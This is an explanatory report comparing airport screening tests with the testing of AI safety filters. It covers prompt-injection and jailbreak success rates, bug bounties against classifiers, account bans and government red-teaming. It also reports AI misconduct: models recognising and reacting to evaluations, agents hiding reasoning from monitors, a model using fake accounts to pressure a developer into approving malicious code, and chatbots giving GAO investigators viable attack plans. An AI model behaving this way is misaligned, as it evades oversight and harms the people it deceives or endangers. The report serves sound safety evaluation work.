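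It is also easier to confirm that an agency acted on a test than that its detection improved. TSA retrained its screeners after 2015, but the evidence that they found more in the 2017 tests is weak. In November 2015, the contractor's first results from the 40 airports, then only weeks old, suggested that TSA's own scores had been too high for years.

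## Models of an attacker who adapts to the safeguard

Retraining and better incentives can fix the weaknesses that testers report, but attackers can look for others. In adversary adaptation, an attacker chooses a method based on what they know or discover about the safeguard. This can make a safeguard much weaker in use than in the laboratory, even if every machine works as certified and every operator stays alert. The FAA's screeners, for example, did worse in more realistic tests.

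### Average and worst-case detection

A laboratory that tests a safeguard on a fixed list of threats can report an average. If *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the detection rates for the *n* threats on the list, and each threat gets the same number of trials, then:

Average detection = (*d*₁ + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

Detection of an informed attacker = the smallest of *d*₁, …, *dₙ*

Suppose a scanner detects four kinds of weapon 99%, 97%, 95% and 49% of the time. Its average is 85%, but an attacker who knows these rates will bring the fourth kind and be detected 49% of the time. If the laboratory adds six more kinds to the test, each detected 99% of the time, the average rises to 93% but the attacker's chances stay the same. The scanner may detect a weapon that the laboratory didn't test even less often.

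The difference can be large. The AI company Anthropic tests how well its models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's safety report on the model Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer tasks. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, but all the successes were in the same task. The success rate in that task was therefore about 7.5%, or 14 times the average.

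A safeguard can also create a weak point. Anthropic's later model, Claude Fable 5.1, has a classifier that diverts some requests about hacking or biology to an older model. In a test on coding tasks, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that the older model answered, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The two groups may not be equally difficult, because the classifier chose which requests to divert. On another benchmark, which used a fixed collection of known attacks, the diversion made no difference, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

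### The same test with a stronger attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a defence against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. Testing against weaker attackers makes good defences look easier to build than they are. In image recognition, researchers have regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences.

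Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 compares two versions of the automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked the same models on the same 40 coding tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column shows results with probes, an extra safeguard that inspects material before the model acts on it.

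| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 91% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 57% | 13% |

Opus 5 was the same model in the first two columns. It looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the stronger one, so a weak test can mislead even someone who only wants to know which product is safer.

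Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same tasks used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each, so the 91% is not a forecast of what would happen in use. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the exact system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

### Repeated attempts and account bans

A low miss rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying for free. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get through a filter and the attempts are independent, so each has a 1% chance whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

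1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that each blocked attempt also carries a 10% chance that the company closes the account. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 1%, loses the account with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 9.9%, and otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%

Bans have cut the attacker's chances by a factor of seven, although the filter blocks no more requests than before. But an attacker with ten accounts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.908¹⁰, or about 62%. Each account lasts about nine attempts on average, so ten accounts give the attacker nearly as many attempts as without bans.

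| Requests that get through | Chance of a ban per blocked attempt | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 18% |

Doubling the chance of a ban helps almost exactly as much as halving the share of requests that get through. Making accounts harder to replace helps too. In the first row, an attacker who could get only two accounts would succeed about 18% of the time. Two companies whose filters block the same share of requests can therefore offer very different protection.

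Bans also affect innocent users. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of losing their account under the 10% rule. A company therefore can't simply ban people at random after a blocked request, and a more selective rule gives an attacker more attempts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to measure blocking and bans together. A red team tries to get harmful requests past a hypothetical developer's safeguards. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open but tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The result is a curve relating hours of effort to the number of harmful requests answered, which the developer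 can compare with how long a novice would be willing to keep trying. This is more informative than a block rate, but it depends on experts' guesses about novices' patience.

Suspensions alone may not deter a persistent tester. GAO got its attack plans even though its prompts triggered safeguards that included suspended accounts.

### Whether attempts are independent

Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan found that a very strong attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100.

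Opus 5's results on the coding tasks have the same pattern. In the earlier of Anthropic's two reports, which did not include diverted requests, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per task should have produced at least one success in about 27 of the 40 tasks, but the attacker succeeded in only 13. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others, and extra attempts at a hard task achieved little.

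This doesn't mean that the independent calculation always exaggerates the danger. For *n* attempts with different chances of success *p*₁ to *pₙ*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the overall risk as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

In an extreme case, one of 100 methods always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one method at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries each method once is certain to succeed. Safeguards with the same average success rate can therefore give almost any level of protection, depending on whether the attacker varies the method. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which raises their later chances, but companies learn from those attempts too and can block methods they have seen.

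Small tests can also miss rare failures. Jones and colleagues note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but would occur about ten times in a million. To forecast such failures, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the simulated attackers did not adapt, so the forecasts cover more attempts of the same kind and not new methods.

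Few developers publish the figures needed to study repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported how the success of prompt injection grew with the number of attempts.

### Security games

The standard game-theory model of an attacker who watches the defence before acting is the security game. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker observes it before picking the best target. An attacker can exploit any gap in a fixed policy, so the defender randomises where the guards go. The attacker may know the odds but not where the guards will be on a given day.

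Suppose one patrol guards two airport terminals. The patrol stops any attack at the terminal where it is, and an unopposed attack causes 3 units of damage at terminal A and 1 at terminal B. The attacker knows the patrol's policy for choosing a terminal and wants to do as much damage as possible.

| Share of days at A | Attacker's choice | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | B | 1 |
| 50% | A | 1.5 |
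| 75% | Either | 0.75 |

Splitting the patrol's time equally is worse than never leaving A, because it guards the more valuable target too little. The best policy makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker. If *c* is the share of days the patrol spends at A, the defender finds this policy by setting the expected damage at A, 3(1 − *c*), equal to the expected damage at B, *c*.

In August 2007, Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR, a program based on this idea, to choose which roads into the airport get a checkpoint and which terminals the dog teams patrol. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how it replaced schedules that officers had drawn up themselves. Those schedules were partly random but had a clear pattern, since no checkpoint ever stayed on the same road for two consecutive days.

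In simulations, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR's method protected the terminals better than six assigned with equal odds. But the simulated attackers chose targets as the model assumes, which favours the method. The checkpoints found 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before the program was introduced. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because the number of checkpoints varied. Drug offenders may also behave differently from terrorists who study the patrols.

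Jain and colleagues consider the program's continued use perhaps the most conclusive evidence in its favour. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that it was still in use. That suggests the police found the program practical, but doesn't show how many attacks it prevented. Jain and colleagues explain that a controlled trial would be hard to run because attackers respond to what they see over time, and switching between schedules would change their behaviour.

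The random back-checks in Gujarat used the same principle, because auditors couldn't save their honest work for the readings that engineers would repeat.

Random checks work best when an attacker who is caught faces a serious penalty. An attacker caught at a checkpoint goes to prison and can't come back the next day to see whether the patrol has moved. If an AI company applied a stricter filter to a random half of requests, an attacker who faced no penalty could resend a blocked request. A company that uses random checks on a chatbot therefore also needs to penalise the attackers it catches.

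### Keeping detection standards secret

TSA classifies its detection standards so that attackers can't look up the weakest one. Whether this helps depends on how much attackers risk by searching for it through trial and error. Suppose a safeguard always stops 19 of 20 possible methods and never stops the other. An attacker who knows which method works will always succeed. If the attacker doesn't know and each failure carries a 50% chance of arrest, the chance of success falls to about 10%. If failures have no consequences, the attacker needs at most 20 attempts, and secrecy only delays success.

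Secrecy should therefore protect airports more than public chatbots, because anyone can experiment on a chatbot at home. Banning accounts slows the experiments, but an attacker who opens a new account can continue where they left off.

In a security game, the defender can reveal the probabilities it uses to choose a schedule, as long as each day's actual schedule stays secret. Jain and colleagues cite a proof that a defender who can commit publicly to a random policy does at least as well in equilibrium as one who can't. By the same reasoning, an AI company could publish how often it reviews suspicious accounts without revealing which accounts it will review.

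Secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing that a standard is old or a weakness remains unfixed. A defender can keep the details secret and still test the safeguard as if the attacker knew them. This protects against leaks, which happened in the airport cases described earlier.

### Unskilled offenders and the spread of methods

Most offenders are not experts, and many give up after one refusal, so the miss rate a skilled tester measures may greatly overstate everyday risk. Suppose 95% of the people who misuse a chatbot are unskilled and succeed 2% of the time, while the other 5% are skilled and succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is 4.9%, but a skilled tester would report 60%.

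Research on internet crime supports this objection. Most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, although many have weaknesses an attacker could exploit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, explains this by the economics of mass attacks. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog might occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Attacks have to be profitable on average, so attackers leave many weaknesses unexploited.

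The argument applies less well to someone who wants to cause a disaster, because a terrorist needs only one success and doesn't have to make a profit. Even in the invented example, the skilled 5% account for about 61% of the successes.

Unskilled users can also copy what skilled users discover. If the skilled users' method reached one in ten unskilled users and worked as well for them, the overall success rate would double to about 10%. Clymer and colleagues expect novices to find methods on social media and black markets, so they want the red team to search there too. Their hypothetical developer would buy methods sold at prices a novice might pay and update its safeguards every 24 hours.

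Attacks developed against one model can also work on later ones. Anthropic reports that prompt injections developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still work on newer models when the extra safeguards are off. GAO's investigators got past the chatbots' safeguards using only common techniques.

None of this measures how quickly methods spread or how many people use them. A company could estimate both from its own records, for instance by counting the accounts that try a newly published method before and after the company blocks it. Until such figures are public, the rate at which a filter misses a skilled tester's attacks is best read as the risk from a determined attacker, and as a warning of what less skilled people may soon be able to do.

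## How AI filters are tested before release, and what changes afterwards

AI filters have no close counterpart to TSA's detection standards. Developers choose what to test before they release a model, run most of the tests themselves and publish the results in a safety report called a system card. Some also give government researchers access to the filter or pay outsiders to attack it. These tests can be demanding, but the developer knows about them, and customers may later use the filter with different settings from those it passed with.

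### Fixed lists and automated attackers

The simplest test is a refusal benchmark. A tester sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. To measure false alarms, the tester also sends a list of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counts how many the model refuses.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) built a small benchmark of this kind by turning chemistry test questions into requests that someone making a weapon might send. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, and three other models complied with fewer than 15%. The team also measured how much chemistry each model knew, because a model that doesn't know the answer can look as safe as one that refuses. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely complied, but it also answered only about 45% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 70% to 75% for GPT-4o. A successor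 that knew more chemistry would depend much more on its safeguards. All four models are now old, but the argument for testing a model both with and without its safeguards still holds.

Fixed lists of test requests also become less useful as filters improve. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model's classifiers had reached the top of the scale on a set of harmful hacking requests. Such a test can still show that a later filter is worse, but not that it is better.

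Anthropic also uses an automated attacker, a model without safety training that stands in for a human red-teamer. It can call the protected model up to 400 times per task, see which calls the classifiers blocked, and try something else. Software checks whether the attacker reached a specific goal in a sealed test environment. Testers who adapt find far more failures than fixed test sets do.

Anthropic rates the severity of a method for getting past its filter by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. It found no evidence of a method in the most severe category for Fable 5.1, but said it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

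### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for a type of filter it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trains them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filter should block and allow. A constitution for chemical weapons might allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with buying restricted chemicals.
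2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, both harmful and harmless.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks.
4. The company trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

The second classifier updates its score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

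Because the training examples are synthetic, the company can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating more. But a test built from similar examples could miss the same attacks the classifier misses. Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside 5,681 attack attempts that used methods not used in training. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without them.

The paper also gives a rare measurement of how much each layer adds. On a sample of requests from human testers, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model that had only its own safety training. A classifier on the requests cut this to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the answers cut it to 0.5%. The second classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the first, so the two did not have all the same weaknesses.

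### The filter that people attacked

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype in a bug bounty, and about 183 actively participated. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer.

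None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on testers' self-reported hours, so it may be too high. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest, so a developer could make a filter look stronger or weaker by choosing different questions.

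The prototype that the bounty testers attacked had such a strict threshold that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which few customers would accept. An improved version blocked 95% of the stored attacks and refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic than the model did without it. But the bounty testers never attacked this version, and it covered only chemical weapons.

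*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further human tests of filters that customers could tolerate. These testers had eight forbidden questions, and a failure counted as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of them. The table compares the two papers.

| Filter | Ordinary traffic refused | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025 paper) | About 44% | About 4,720 hours by human testers | No method answered all ten questions |
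| Improved version (2025 paper) | 0.38 points more than without it | 5,681 stored attacks | 95% blocked |
| Last-generation filter (2026 paper) | 0.073% | 695,000 queries by human testers | 13 high-risk failures; four methods answered all eight questions |
| Production version (2026 paper) | 0.05% | 198,000 queries by human testers, about 1,736 hours | One high-risk failure; no method answered all eight |

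The last-generation filter had the same basic design as the prototype, with one classifier for requests and another for answers, but a far lower false alarm rate. Testers fully bypassed it four times, which they had not managed with the prototype. The higher threshold is a likely reason, but it may not be the only one, because the questions, the protected model and the classifiers had also changed.

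The production version replaces the two classifiers with a first check that takes little compute and runs on all traffic, and a second that takes more and runs only on traffic the first flags as suspicious. The first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity as it writes. Over a month in which Anthropic ran the system alongside real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second check. The final refusal rate was 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

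That month was a field test of false alarms but not of misses. A developer can count refusals in real traffic, but a harmful request that gets through looks like any other answered request unless someone examines it. Similarly, TSA's body scanners could count alarms but not the weapons they missed.

Cunningham and colleagues have only thin evidence for calling the production version the most robust system they evaluated. It had one high-risk failure in 198,000 queries. At the last-generation filter's failure rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 such failures on average, but testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time if the queries were independent. An intermediate version had five failures in 569,000 queries, a rate that would predict 1.7 in 198,000, so a single failure hardly distinguishes the production version from the intermediate one. The saving in computing power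 is much clearer, because the production version needs less than 4% of the extra computing power that the last-generation filter did.

The choice of testers also affects the result. No bounty participant found a method that got answers to all eight questions from the intermediate version, but expert testers outside the bounty did. Cunningham and colleagues note that the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

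### Hours until a successful break

A filter that will eventually fail can still be useful if breaking it takes long enough. Developers therefore report how long testers needed, which can mean either the successful tester's time or the total for all testers. The tester who found the one high-risk failure in the production version took 30 hours, while all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours.

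The total hours spent by all testers are the better guide to how often a filter will fail, because they include the time of people who found nothing. At one success per 1,736 hours, 1,000 attackers spending 30 hours each would succeed about 17 times. But a rate based on a single success is very uncertain. If successes arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one success per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

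Testers' hours are also hard to compare, because experts with automated tools can do more in an hour than newcomers, and bounty testers may stop once they have earned the reward. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes. The time testers take to break a filter is therefore most useful for comparing filters that the same kind of tester attacked under the same rules. It does not predict how long a filter will last after release.

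### Access for government researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Both can see much more than an ordinary user. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes OpenAI's work with the British institute between May and August 2025. The company supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring. This access helps testers find out why a safeguard fails, which an outsider often can't do.

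This kind of access has helped companies find weaknesses in their products. OpenAI's engineers thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker until government researchers found a way to exploit them that worked half the time. Anthropic learned of a way around its safeguards that was so serious that the company rebuilt their whole architecture instead of patching the flaw. CyberScoop got both accounts from the companies, which could choose what to disclose but had little to gain by inventing weaknesses in their own products.

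In 2026 the US government widened the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft (Rozen and Godoy, *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*). OpenAI and Anthropic had joined voluntarily. Developers that give access voluntarily can also withhold it. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AISI out of a model's pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

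Even with full access, researchers can test only the safeguards that exist at the time. They learn little about the settings the developer will use six months later.

### Thresholds that move after release

A classifier scores the same text the same way at the end of a night as at the beginning, so the research on fatigue during long watches does not apply to it. But people choose its threshold and rules, and they can change both after release.

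Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, two months after releasing the model. It cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter still restricted professional biology research and drug development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

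The 85% cut in false alarms could have come with or without an increase in missed dangerous questions. Anthropic said the change made the classifiers better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. In the screening model described earlier, a better classifier, with a sensitivity of 3 instead of 2, could cut false alarms by 85% without missing more dangerous questions. Raising the old classifier's threshold would cut false alarms by the same amount but increase the share of dangerous questions missed from 16% to about 49%. Finding out whether misses increased requires measuring them before and after the change.

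A similar change may follow for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attacks while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms, so the company intends to relax the filter later. This may do no harm if its classifiers improve enough, but the results from September will apply to a stricter filter than the one customers later use.

Developers also tighten filters. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier, after a method of bypassing its safeguards had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked that method in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it doesn't measure the filter's overall detection rate, because an attacker who knows about the fix will try another method.

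### Settings and software around the filter

A filter can also fail because someone has switched it off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. No test of the classifiers could have found this, because they were not running. The contractors were not the general public, so the case is weak evidence of how many dangerous answers reached an attacker, but it shows that a developer can overlook a missing safeguard for almost a year.

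The bug bounty on the prototype uncovered a smaller fault of this kind. One tester seemed to have beaten the prototype completely. Anthropic found that the classifier had worked, but a software error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the classifier flagged an answer. The bounty exposed the error because people attacked the whole running system, whereas a laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

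A safeguard's description can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later it added a note that the original text had described the "initial version" of its safeguards against misuse in developing advanced AI models.

The same model can also be released with different filters. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testing one therefore reveals little about the filter on the other.

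Pre-release tests can also make a product look less safe than it is. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 responds to malicious requests while working as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Opus 5.5 refused these requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through. A high miss rate for the model alone does not imply a high miss rate for the product.

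### Long conversations

Many benchmarks consist of single requests, but a real user can spend hours in one conversation. A model's results on single requests and longer conversations can move in different directions. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than its predecessor. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on covert attempts to influence public opinion. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than recent models on single harmful requests but about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A developer that published only one of these scores could give the wrong impression of an update.

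Some tests also leave out the longest conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on stored attacks, they cut each conversation to at most 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words. An agent that reads many files can easily exceed that. The limit did not apply to their human testers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave longer tasks more weight in the training data for its hacking classifiers.

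This evidence shows that short tests can mislead, but not how often long conversations get past filters in actual use. To measure that, a developer would have to sample and check its real traffic.

### People who review flagged accounts

Human reviewers are the part of an AI filter most like an airport checkpoint. A company may ask them to decide whether a flagged conversation is dangerous and whether to close the account. Even if the classifier is excellent, almost all the conversations they review may be harmless.

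Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 0.05% of all requests, including nine of the dangerous ones. Reviewers then have 5,000 flagged requests to check, and fewer than one in 500 of these is dangerous, a lower rate than that of cancer in the mammogram study described earlier.

The low-prevalence effect could therefore make reviewers too quick to clear an account, but no documented case of this at an AI company turned up, nor did a published miss rate for reviewers. Unlike airport screeners, reviewers can read a whole conversation without a queue waiting, and they can check the account's earlier activity. A company could measure its reviewers' miss rate with seeded tests, as airports do with threat image projection.

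### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's test-recognising software, it can arise without anyone intending it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned on 2 December that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

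A model that considers whether it is being tested may still dismiss the idea, or behave the same either way. So the 96% does not measure how often the test gave a false result. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity during a test, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice.

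| Model | Test transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a reader can't correct the test result without knowing the direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, so that the test overstates its safety. It might also decide that a dangerous scenario is only pretend and go along with it, so that the test understates its safety. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

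The uncertainty already affects how researchers interpret real results. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The improvement should carry over to normal use if it comes from training but may disappear if it comes from awareness, and researchers can't tell which from the test score alone.

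The trend is likely to make this harder to settle. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that oversight relies on were weakening faster than they had expected.

### Why a separate classifier is less affected

These figures come mostly from tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether an agent breaks rules while it works. They do not measure whether a filter stops a user's harmful request. Evaluation awareness matters for the filter's second layer, the model's trained refusals, because a model could refuse a request that looks like a test but answer the same request when it appears to come from a real customer.

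A separate classifier only turns text into a score, and it gives the same text the same score whether a tester or an attacker sent it. A developer could still train the classifier on examples that resemble its tests too closely, but it would then do badly on unfamiliar requests in general, and testers should be able to detect this by varying their requests.

Two of the newer designs are less independent of the model. A classifier that checks answers works only from what the model writes, so its input changes if the model answers differently in a test. A probe reads the model's internal activity, which might also differ when the model detects signs of a test. Whether this makes a probe less reliable is an open question, which a developer could study by running the same harmful requests with and without those signs.

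### Companies that recognise a tester

A developer can also recognise the person behind an account. Anthropic chose the participants in its bug bounty, so it knew they were testers. A covert tester tries to look like an ordinary customer, but the developer could still identify the tester from payment details, internet addresses or an unusual run of dangerous requests.

Detecting suspicious behaviour is part of the safeguard. A company that closes a tester's account after repeated dangerous requests would do the same to an attacker, so the suspensions that GAO's investigators encountered are a valid test result. Recognising a tester spoils the test only if the company treats the tester differently from an attacker who behaves the same way.

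A company could apply a different filter to a covert tester than to the public without intending to cheat. Developers already apply different filters to different accounts, as they do for organisations with access to Mythos, and a company might exempt known red-teamers from bans so that they can keep working. If a covert tester's account ended up on such a list, the test would measure a weaker filter than the public gets. A company that wanted a good result could instead apply a stricter filter to a suspected tester. We found no documented case of either. But TSA's local testers probably inflated checkpoint scores just because officers recognised them, and an AI company knows far more about its customers than an officer knows about a passenger.

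## What covert tests of public AI chatbots found

In spring 2026, GAO investigators used ordinary accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to ask for help planning attacks. Safeguards triggered on all four chatbots, but all four still gave the investigators information that GAO judged viable. Campaign groups, academics and a competitor have also tested public chatbots, sometimes posing as teenagers.

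### How GAO set up its test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to study how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). One was a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm.

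GAO tested the four most used platforms as of April 2026, which makes the result relevant to many people. But an attacker who adapts would look for the product with the weakest safeguards, however few people use it. The attacker could also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can close their account. The test therefore doesn't measure the easiest way for an attacker to get such help from AI.

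GAO investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. Random assignment kept them from favoring a company with an easier scenario, even unintentionally. But with so few tests, if one platform gives a vaguer plan than another, the reason could be the platform, the scenario or luck.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the test, the investigators signed up as individual subscribers and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. A company that looked at one of these accounts would have seen an ordinary customer making alarming requests.

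An investigator posing as a novice still has a professional's patience and judgement, even though the company sees only the persona. GAO warned that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A test with real novices would better show how far most people would get before giving up.

Brinsa reports that the investigators also decided in advance to end each test as soon as a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The time limit makes it possible for a platform to pass, because without one a tester could keep trying until something worked and then report a failure. But since each test stopped at the first such answer, the results can't show how often the same platform would fail if someone repeated the test.

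### What the investigators got

Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours, under half the time allowed. Bot Mutiny reports that both platforms in the bomb scenario gave an exact date and time, while one platform in the grid scenario gave only a season and the other gave no timing. All four suggested targets and a method.

To check the chatbots' answers, GAO investigators visited suggested locations and consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They also consulted a specialist from an association of electricity companies and checked that the suggested materials were on sale, Brinsa adds. They did not build a bomb or attack anything, and GAO acknowledged that safety concerns and lack of time had kept it from verifying every step.

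The investigators found mistakes in the plans. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Someone who visited the site would probably notice errors like these, but a novice would be much less likely to notice a technical error in weapon instructions, and such an error could make an attack fail.

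Brinsa explains that GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information. Whether the attack would then succeed depends on other things, including the police. The finding is an expert judgement about information, backed by some physical checks. It is stronger evidence than a chatbot answer that only looks dangerous, but weaker than a demonstration that the plan works.

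### Safeguards that triggered too early or too late

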